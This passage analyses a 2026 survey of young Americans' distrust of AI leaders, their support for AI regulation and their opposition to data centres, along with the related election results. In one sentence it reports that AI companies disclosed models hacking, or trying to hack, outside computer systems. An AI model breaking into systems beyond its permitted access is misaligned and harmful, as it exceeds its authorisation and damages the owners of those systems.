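AI can also harm careers without reducing employment. So far, base pay in occupations exposed to AI has changed little relative to other occupations, although the ADP figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs. Some harm wouldn't appear in pay data. In the Harvard poll, 41% of young people expected AI to make work less meaningful, while 14% expected it to make work more meaningful.

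Three of the nine leaders have also spoken publicly about jobs, and they disagree. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Altman has said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred, and Huang calls talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense", as Fairlie and Wu recount. Amodei's five-year period ends in 2030, when the youngest respondents will be about 22 and many will be looking for their first full-time job.

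## What regulation did respondents want?

In the survey, 40% of respondents said the federal government should set the rules for AI, 36% preferred an independent expert body, and 8% thought AI shouldn't be regulated. On data centres, 60% said construction must slow down and 15% wanted to speed it up.

### Who should set the rules

Seventy-six percent of respondents chose one of the two rule-makers, but neither had a majority. The federal government led by four points, but the margin of error for that lead is about five points even before allowing for weighting.

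The answers also don't show what rules respondents wanted or how strict those rules should be. Someone who only wants companies to label AI-generated pictures and someone who wants to ban more powerful models could both have chosen the federal government.

The three published answers leave about 16% of respondents unaccounted for. 凤凰网 reports that three-quarters wanted the federal government or an independent body, rather than AI companies, to regulate AI. Self-regulation may therefore have been one of the missing answers, although the article doesn't list the options. Other respondents may have chosen state governments or said they didn't know.

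Respondents preferred an outside rule-maker by almost five to one, even if all 16% chose the companies. If that 16% all wanted some other outside body, support for some kind of regulation was as high as 92%.

### Is the government doing enough?

Other pollsters asked whether the government is doing enough, which is closer to asking whether people want more rules. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 74% of 18- to 29-year-olds said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 18% said about the right amount and 9% said too much.

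In a March poll, Quinnipiac University asked more simply whether the government was doing enough to regulate the use of AI (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Of Gen Z adults, 78% said it wasn't and 13% said it was. The University of Southern California surveyed 2,980 Americans in October, and 74% of Gen Z and millennials said the government was doing too little (Millman, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, 2026).

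These results fit with the CNBC survey, but the share of young people who oppose *new* rules is likely to be well above the survey's 8%. In the Annenberg poll, 27% of young adults thought the government had already done enough or too much. Many of them would probably still have named a rule-maker if asked, because people who are satisfied with the current rules don't necessarily want to have none.

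Most Democrats and most Republicans want more AI regulation, though support is higher among Democrats. In the USC survey, 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said the government was doing too little on AI. In Annenberg's survey, the figures were 80% and 58%. If the CNBC sample included too many Democrats, that could have inflated its measure of support for regulation, but it couldn't account for all of that support.

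Quinnipiac also asked about AI-generated images and audio in political ads. Only 7% of Gen Z adults thought the federal government should leave them unregulated, almost the same as CNBC's 8%, but 47% wanted to require disclosure and 43% wanted a ban. Respondents to the CNBC survey could have been just as divided over what they wanted a rule-maker to do.

### What each option would mean

The federal government can set the rules only if Congress writes them into law or gives an agency the power to do so. By August 2026, Congress had done little of either. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish someone's intimate images without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. General laws against fraud and discrimination also apply to companies that use AI. But no federal law required developers to test a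 new AI model before releasing it.

Some states had gone further. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. A Texas law that also took effect in January bans a few uses of AI, such as systems designed to encourage self-harm.

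President Trump has argued for a single national standard, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Respondents who chose "the federal government" may therefore have wanted either more regulation than exists now or light national rules that override stricter state ones. Other polls found demand for more regulation, which suggests that most young people meant the first.

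In February and March, Annenberg asked whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI. Half of 18- to 29-year-olds chose the federal government, 15% chose state governments, and 36% weren't sure. Annenberg didn't offer an expert body as an answer, which may be why support for the federal government was ten points higher than in the CNBC survey.

An independent expert body would probably be part of the federal government or work under its authority, because only federal law can give a body the power to make binding rules for companies across the country. One model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants. Its five members serve fixed terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. Another is the private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. An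 expert body without legal powers could only recommend standards, which companies could ignore.

Even an independent agency isn't fully separate from politics. The president nominates the members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in June 2025 Trump dismissed one of them years before his term was due to end.

The 36% may have cared less about the legal form than about keeping politicians away from the details. In the USC survey, 59% of adults said they didn't trust the national government to act in society's best interest on data centres. Millman reports that 71% said the same of big tech companies. People who distrust both have an obvious reason to prefer experts. Those who chose the federal government don't necessarily trust it either, since they may only have thought it the best option offered.

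### Opposition to data centres

CNBC asked about the pace of data-centre construction in general, while Annenberg and Quinnipiac asked about building near respondents' homes. The next table compares the results for young adults. Its last column leaves out those who were neutral or had no opinion.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Against | For | Neither or no opinion | Against, among those who took a side |
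|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC/Generation Lab, August (18–34) | Slowing or speeding up construction | 60% | 15% | 25% | 80% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July (18–29) | New data centres in your area | 70% | 8% | 22% | 90% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March (18–29) | New data centres in your area | 58% | 10% | 33% | 85% |
| Quinnipiac University, March (Gen Z adults) | An AI data centre in your community | 74% | 20% | 6% | 79% |

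Quinnipiac found 16 points more opposition than Annenberg did at about the same time, but also 10 points more support, probably because Annenberg offered "neither" as an answer and Quinnipiac didn't. Some of the difference could also be chance, because Annenberg surveyed few young adults.

Opposition in the Annenberg surveys rose by 12 points between spring and summer, among both young adults and adults as a whole. It rose most among people aged 65 and over, from 41% to 57%. Young adults were still the most opposed, but the gap between them and older people had narrowed.

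People can oppose data centres without wanting less AI. Quinnipiac gave opponents of data centres, of all ages, a list of three reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Dislike of AI wasn't on the list, so the poll can't show how much it mattered. But many people evidently had practical objections that would apply to any large industrial building with the same demands.

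In Annenberg's spring survey, 53% of young adults expected AI to have a negative effect on household utility costs over the next ten years, compared with 25% of people aged 65 and over. *Meet the Gen Zers fighting back against AI data centers* (Tuddenham, 2026) cites a Bloomberg News analysis which found that, in some areas near significant data-centre activity, wholesale electricity cost as much as 267% more in a single month than it had five years earlier. Household bills have risen much less, because wholesale power typically makes up only 30% to 50% of a bill.

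Another common objection is to data centres' effect on the environment, which 54% of adults under 30 say is mostly negative (Stewart and Tanner, 2026, *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z’s trust in AI*).

### From local protests to the midterm elections

Politicians were already trying to slow construction when CNBC published the survey. Maine's legislature had passed a temporary ban on large new data centres, but the governor vetoed it. 凤凰网 linked the 60% result to recent efforts by the governors of New York and Texas to slow construction. On 21 September the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, told the state's environmental regulator to halt data-centre permits, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

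Some of the local opposition came from people too young to take part in the survey. In Spartanburg, South Carolina, members of a high school chapter of Voters of Tomorrow spoke against a proposed data centre. In September, the county council passed a one-year moratorium five to one, exempting a data centre already under construction. Tuddenham also reports that campaigns had spent $45 million that year on political ads that mentioned data centres, and that most of the ads opposed them.

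On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the side favouring restrictions won all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that Conneaut and Sunbury banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts of power, while Granville and Urbana banned all data centres. A Wisconsin community now requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

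Residents of Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, approved a ban and removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project.

In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters of all ages said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. The poll is a better guide to nationwide opinion than the 41 votes on data centres, 40 of which opponents won, because places that hold such votes are more likely than others to have a proposed site or an organised campaign against one. The results of those votes also don't show how people aged 18 to 34 voted.

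Stanciuc reports that 56% in the same poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. A voter can have several major reasons, so AI and data centres did not necessarily decide those votes. Ruddock (2026), who opposes the building boom, concedes in the opinion piece *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that single issues rarely decide statewide races and that the cost of living was also on voters' minds.

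The elections for governor could matter more than the local bans. A company that can't build in Piqua may be able to build in the next county, but a state moratorium would block construction across a much larger area. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott after campaigning for a moratorium, to be lifted once Texas had new laws covering property rights, electricity, water and air. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have also called for a pause. Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity.

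Georgia's Democrats also won control of the commission that regulates the state's electricity companies, for the first time since 1996. According to Ruddock, the political fundraising group Leading the Future achieved little with the millions it spent on races across the country. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

### Federal proposals

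States and towns can slow data-centre construction because they control land use and many of the permits, but a town can't decide how companies in California train or test their AI models. The November votes therefore did more for the 60% who wanted slower construction than for the 76% who wanted the federal government or experts to make the rules for AI.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on data centres, as Stewart and Tanner noted in July. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, supports federal regulation of the data-centre industry. After the election, Democratic Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", which suggests that Democrats plan to investigate technology companies as well as legislate.

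By early December, Congress had passed neither a moratorium nor general rules for AI. Until January 2029, any such bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. In July 2025 he signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres.

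## What explains the distrust, and how have the leaders answered it?

The published survey results don't include respondents' reasons for distrusting the nine leaders. Every explanation is therefore an inference from respondents' other answers, other polls or the news, and some of the people offering explanations stand to benefit if theirs is accepted.

A good explanation has to account for both the high distrust of all nine leaders and Palantir's place at the bottom. At least 65% of respondents distrusted each leader, which suggests that something the nine have in common counted against them, although the lack of a "don't know" answer may have contributed. Respondents also seem to have reacted to individuals or their companies, since Karp's distrust share was 16 points above Nadella's. Without Nadella and the two Palantir executives, the other six leaders are within seven points of one another,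 and unfamiliarity could explain some of that spread.

### Distrust of institutions in general

Beschloss called young people "thumbs-down on everything" when he discussed the Axios poll. In that poll, 36% trusted neither party to lower the cost of living, a larger share than trusted the Democrats or the Republicans. Beschloss also told Talev that AI is an easy target because people can blame "one faceless thing" for their troubles.

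Young Americans also report little trust in other institutions. In Harvard IOP's spring 2026 poll of 18- to 29-year-olds, only 39% trusted the military to do the right thing all or most of the time, 28% the Supreme Court, 19% the president, 16% Congress and 15% the federal government. The Supreme Court's share is close to the average of 27% who trusted the nine leaders on AI in the CNBC/Generation Lab survey, but the two polls can't show whether young Americans trust judges more than technology executives, because they offered different answers. The CNBC/Generation Lab survey offered only "trust" and "don't trust". Harvard also offered "some of the time", and the 43% who picked that for the Supreme Court could have chosen either answer if they'd had only those two.

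Young people were also hostile to big companies a year before the survey. Korea Daily's *Most Young Workers Value Career Growth Over Work-Life Balance* reports on a 2025 CNBC survey, apparently also conducted with Generation Lab, in which 68% of respondents considered Tesla unethical or harmful, 64% Meta, 61% Amazon, 61% Boeing and 51% ExxonMobil. The article doesn't connect these answers with AI.

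Korea Daily reports a sample of 18,000 workers aged 18 to 34, but that number is probably a mistake. The other known CNBC/Generation Lab polls, such as the one Gates described, each had just over 1,000 respondents. With a sample that small, the margin of error would be three points instead of 0.7. The majorities against Tesla, Meta, Amazon and Boeing would still be clear, but the true figure for ExxonMobil could be above or below 50%.

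The 2025 figures for Tesla and Meta are close to the shares of respondents who distrusted Musk (70%) and Zuckerberg (71%) in August 2026. Both men seem to have been about as unpopular before anyone asked about their conduct on AI. The hostility also extends beyond technology companies to Boeing, an aircraft maker.

Young people do trust some experts and technology brands. In November 2025, 79% told the Harvard Institute of Politics that they trusted their own doctor for advice on vaccines, and 76% trusted scientists and researchers. Morning Consult's *Gen Z’s Most Trusted Brands (And More!)* (2025) ranked YouTube first. Alphabet owns YouTube, but only 26% of CNBC's respondents trusted Alphabet's chief executive.

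Technology companies have also lost more trust than most institutions. Josie Stewart and Brooke Tanner of the Brookings Institution cite a 2023 analysis that found the youngest Americans had lost confidence in major technology companies faster than any other age group. They see the reaction to newer companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as largely an extension of that loss. Distrust of large technology companies would explain why all nine leaders did badly, but not why Karp did so much worse than Nadella, who runs one of the largest.

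### Fear for jobs

TechRadar wrote that the reasons for the distrust were "fairly clear to spot" and pointed to the 45% who expected AI to hurt their careers. But it did not report whether those respondents were more likely than others to distrust the leaders, which would be needed to show a link.

The published totals show that job fears can't be the whole explanation. Even if all of the 45% of respondents who expected harm to their careers distrusted Karp, the other 36 points of his 81% total would have to come from the 55% who didn't expect harm, so at least 65% of that group (36 out of 55) distrusted him. The same calculation gives at least 56% for Amodei and 36% for Nadella. The real figures are higher if any of the respondents who expected harm trusted the leader in question.

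Job fears don't match the ranking either. Altman's company makes the best-known product that could replace office workers, but he was the second most trusted of the nine. Palantir sells mainly to governments and businesses, and few young people worried about finding work are likely to think of it first.

Changes over time also give reason to doubt that job fears explain the distrust. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 12 points between 2024 and 2026, according to Pew. Yet the shares who distrusted Musk and Zuckerberg in CNBC's August 2026 survey were almost the same as the shares of under-30s who viewed them unfavourably in Pew's early 2025 survey. The questions differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

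Even if the people who fear for their careers turn out to be the most distrustful, the distrust may have come first. Someone who already distrusts technology executives might expect them to use AI to cut jobs.

Job fears could more plausibly explain part of why young people distrust all nine leaders, because those in both parties have them. In Harvard's November poll, 66% of young Democrats and 59% of young Republicans saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. But young people have other worries about AI too. Stewart and Tanner cite a September 2025 Pew survey in which 61% of adults under 30 said AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, and 58% said it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

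### What the companies have done

The argument that company conduct causes distrust is strongest for Palantir, which works for US immigration authorities, the Pentagon and Israel. Two of those customers are unpopular with young Americans. In Harvard's spring poll, 44% said the immigration agency ICE makes communities less safe, while 18% said it makes them safer. In the same poll, 46% said the relationship with Israel was mostly a burden to the United States, and 16% said it was mostly a benefit. The military was the most trusted institution on Harvard's list, so Palantir's work for the Pentagon may have hurt Karp's rating less. Palantir's work would affect his rating only among respondents who know what the company does, and it is unclear how many do.

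Security incidents explain less of the distrust. In July and August 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked, or tried to hack, outside computer systems. TechSpot mentions incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If these incidents had been the main cause, Altman would have ranked near the bottom, but he didn't. Some respondents may not have heard about them yet, because the survey took place in early August.

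Meta has a longer record of scandals. In mid-August, Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, reported that courts had recently ordered the company to pay nearly $1 billion over harm to children and teenagers. It also quoted Russell Brandom, AI editor of the technology site TechCrunch, who thinks people distrust Zuckerberg's plans for AI because of their experience with social media. That sounds plausible, but Zuckerberg's 71% is slightly below the average for the nine. The News International linked the distrust to Meta's agreement to pay up to $17 billion to settle a lawsuit over social media's effects on young people. But Meta agreed to the settlement about two weeks after CNBC published the survey, so it can't have influenced the answers.

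Some people may be reacting to what AI products have already done. In *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology*, Dupré lists air pollution from xAI's data centre in Memphis, the use of copyrighted works to train models, and mental breakdowns among heavy users of chatbots. Smaller episodes may matter too. Stewart and Tanner recall that in late 2025 OpenAI tested app suggestions in ChatGPT that many users mistook for advertisements. The company dropped them within days, then announced a trial of real advertisements a few months later.

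Conduct is a weaker explanation for distrust of the leaders at the top of the ranking. Nadella has no scandal as prominent as Zuckerberg's or Karp's, yet 65% of respondents distrusted him.

### Politics and wealth

The nine leaders are rich, and their industry is supported by a president whom 70% of 18- to 29-year-olds disapproved of in Harvard's spring poll. Gizmodo reported the distrust alongside respondents' favourable view of democratic socialism, and the two could easily be connected.

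A turn towards socialism is unlikely to explain the distrust, though, because young people seem to be losing interest in both the "capitalism" and "socialism" labels. In the Harvard Institute of Politics' polls, the share of young people who support capitalism fell from 45% in 2020 to 39% in 2025, while the share who support democratic socialism fell from 40% to 29%.

Young people's own finances may matter more than ideology, because people who don't expect to share in the gains from AI have less reason to trust those who will. Support for capitalism was 54% among those doing well financially and 31% among those struggling or just getting by. Stewart and Tanner make a similar point about AI, noting that 34% of workers earning $100,000 or more use it, compared with 9% of those earning under $30,000.

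But distrust doesn't rise with a leader's wealth. Musk is the richest person on the list, and only Nadella and Altman did better.

Party politics could explain why Thiel did badly, but then Musk should have done badly too. Perhaps he did badly among Democrats and made up for it among Republicans, but only results by party could show that. Even so, Democrats alone can't account for the distrust. If 37% of the CNBC sample were Democrats, as in the Axios sample, and all of them distrusted Thiel, then two-thirds of the other respondents must have distrusted him too for the total to reach 79%. Under the same assumptions, at least 52% of non-Democrats distrusted Musk. Many non-Democrats are independents who lean Democratic, but the distrust clearly extends beyond one party's supporters.

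The most likely explanation is that a low opinion of large technology companies and the people who run them reduced trust in all nine leaders, and that Palantir's work and politics further reduced trust in Karp and Thiel. Job fears probably added to the distrust, but no one knows by how much.

### Who blames the "doomers"?

Two of the nine leaders had commented on AI's unpopularity months before the survey. In January 2026, Huang said on a podcast that the backlash had been "extremely hurtful" and blamed "doomers" for spreading a negative story about AI. In February, Altman said the public's embrace of AI felt "sort of surprisingly slow" given what the technology makes possible. He was talking about how quickly people take up AI, not whether they trust him. Dupré quotes both men as examples of how poorly AI executives understand the public.

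In August, Zuckerberg took Huang's side in a 6,500-word essay about the future of AI. He found it "surprising" that many people developing AI talk about it with so much "doom". Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*, read this as a jab at Amodei and accused executives of treating distrust as something that better messaging can fix.

According to the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA, the investor Gavin Baker argued that Amodei's warnings had helped cause the American backlash, especially against data centres, and that Amodei should speak more positively about his industry.

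The journalist Catherina Gioino made a more detailed version of this argument in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (2026). She compares Anthropic to airlines, which learned long ago to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising because it makes people think of crashes. By the 1930s, they avoided pictures of mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work. She argues that when Amodei presents Anthropic as the company most committed to safety, he implies that AI is dangerous.

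The timing partly supports this theory. Amodei issued his best-known warning about jobs in 2025, and the share of under-30s more concerned than excited about AI rose 16 points between 2024 and 2026. A larger share of respondents also distrusted Amodei than distrusted Huang or Zuckerberg, who prefer to talk about AI's benefits.

But there are good reasons to doubt it. About half of American adults didn't know who Amodei was in April, and respondents' unfamiliarity with him could explain his lower rating. They may still have heard warnings from other people. Huang and Zuckerberg gained little from their optimism, since about seven in ten respondents distrusted each of them. And opponents of data centres in a Quinnipiac poll mostly objected to electricity costs and water use, although the poll didn't offer fear of AI as an answer.

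Airlines benefited from careful advertising, but also from flying becoming much safer. A passenger who lands safely has a reason to trust the airline next time.

### Amodei's "crisis of trust"

Amodei replied to Baker on X on 15 August, two days after CNBC published the survey. He agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but didn't think the main cause was AI leaders' warnings about risks, including his own. He called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that goes back decades (quoted in Willison, 2026). He wrote that ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over".

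This is much the same explanation as Beschloss's, and it is convenient for Amodei because it spreads the blame over many institutions and several decades. But he also accepted some of the blame. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they hadn't yet delivered on their promises to benefit the world. He said most people think it is deceptive to claim that AI will cure cancer, and "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer".

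An OpenAI employee replied that breakthroughs wouldn't be enough, because the pharmaceutical industry produces them all the time and is still one of the least trusted industries. She expected people to judge AI companies on their prices, lobbying and secrecy too, and on who ends up with the money and the power (Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*). Harvard's November poll supports her. Only 43% of young people trusted pharmaceutical companies for advice on vaccines, a little over half the share who trusted their own doctor.

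Amodei pledged to avoid empty promises and be honest about the risks, but both he and Altman have become less gloomy about jobs. Amodei now describes AI as multiplying what workers can produce. Ma (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that the two men changed their tone as their companies prepared to go public. They may have had good reasons, but a young person who heard the earlier warnings could just as easily conclude that the two men are telling investors what investors want to hear.

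### From public relations to regulation

Amodei also asked for rules that would bind his own company. He wants mandatory outside testing of all AI models trained with large amounts of computing power, and he wants the government to have the power to halt unsafe deployments, according to 商傳媒's *Anthropic執行長直指AI信任危機 非溝通問題* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports. Like Gioino, he used aviation as his example, but he argued that federal safety rules made flying safer without destroying the industry.

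According to Ma, Amodei also supports a body like FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers. Such a body would be close to the "independent expert body" that 36% of respondents preferred.

Critics of such plans say that large companies use regulation to keep out smaller competitors. Amodei answered that Anthropic has supported policies that slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate power, but attributed this to the cost of building it, because models get better as developers spend more on them.

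In September, Amodei went further, telling CBS News that "we need to slow down" and that the industry had lied about the risks "for too long" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). Two days later, Kahn's *Push for AI regulation mounts* (2026) reported that President Trump had resisted the calls for a slowdown and attacked Anthropic. So one of the least trusted leaders in the survey was asking for something close to what most respondents wanted. The government, which 40% of respondents wanted to write the rules, was refusing part of it.

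Stewart and Tanner had argued in July that policy, not public relations, would decide whether Gen Z trusts AI. They think executives misread the problem when they soften their predictions about layoffs or promise to pay for their data centres' electricity, because these voluntary gestures are unlikely to address the major risks to the public or the unequal sharing of burdens and benefits. Every major technology creates winners and losers, and many young people have concluded that they will be among the losers. Stewart and Tanner want to change that through binding protections for workers, creators and the environment. Microsoft donates to Brookings, but the argument hardly serves the company's interests, since it would have to obey such rules.

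This fits the survey better than Huang's explanation does, since respondents who chose a rule-maker far outnumbered those who wanted no regulation. It also doesn't depend on young people coming to like Altman or Zuckerberg. But young people don't trust the rule-makers either. Only 15% of Harvard's respondents trusted the federal government to do the right thing all or most of the time.

Regulation might make young people more confident in chatbots without making AI companies any more popular, since people can evidently rely on a product without trusting its maker. Vaccines need federal approval before sale, and in Harvard's November poll 67% of young people were very or fairly confident that vaccines are safe, far more than trusted pharmaceutical companies' advice about them. However, some of that confidence must come from doctors, whom most young people trust and know personally, and AI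 has no obvious equivalent.
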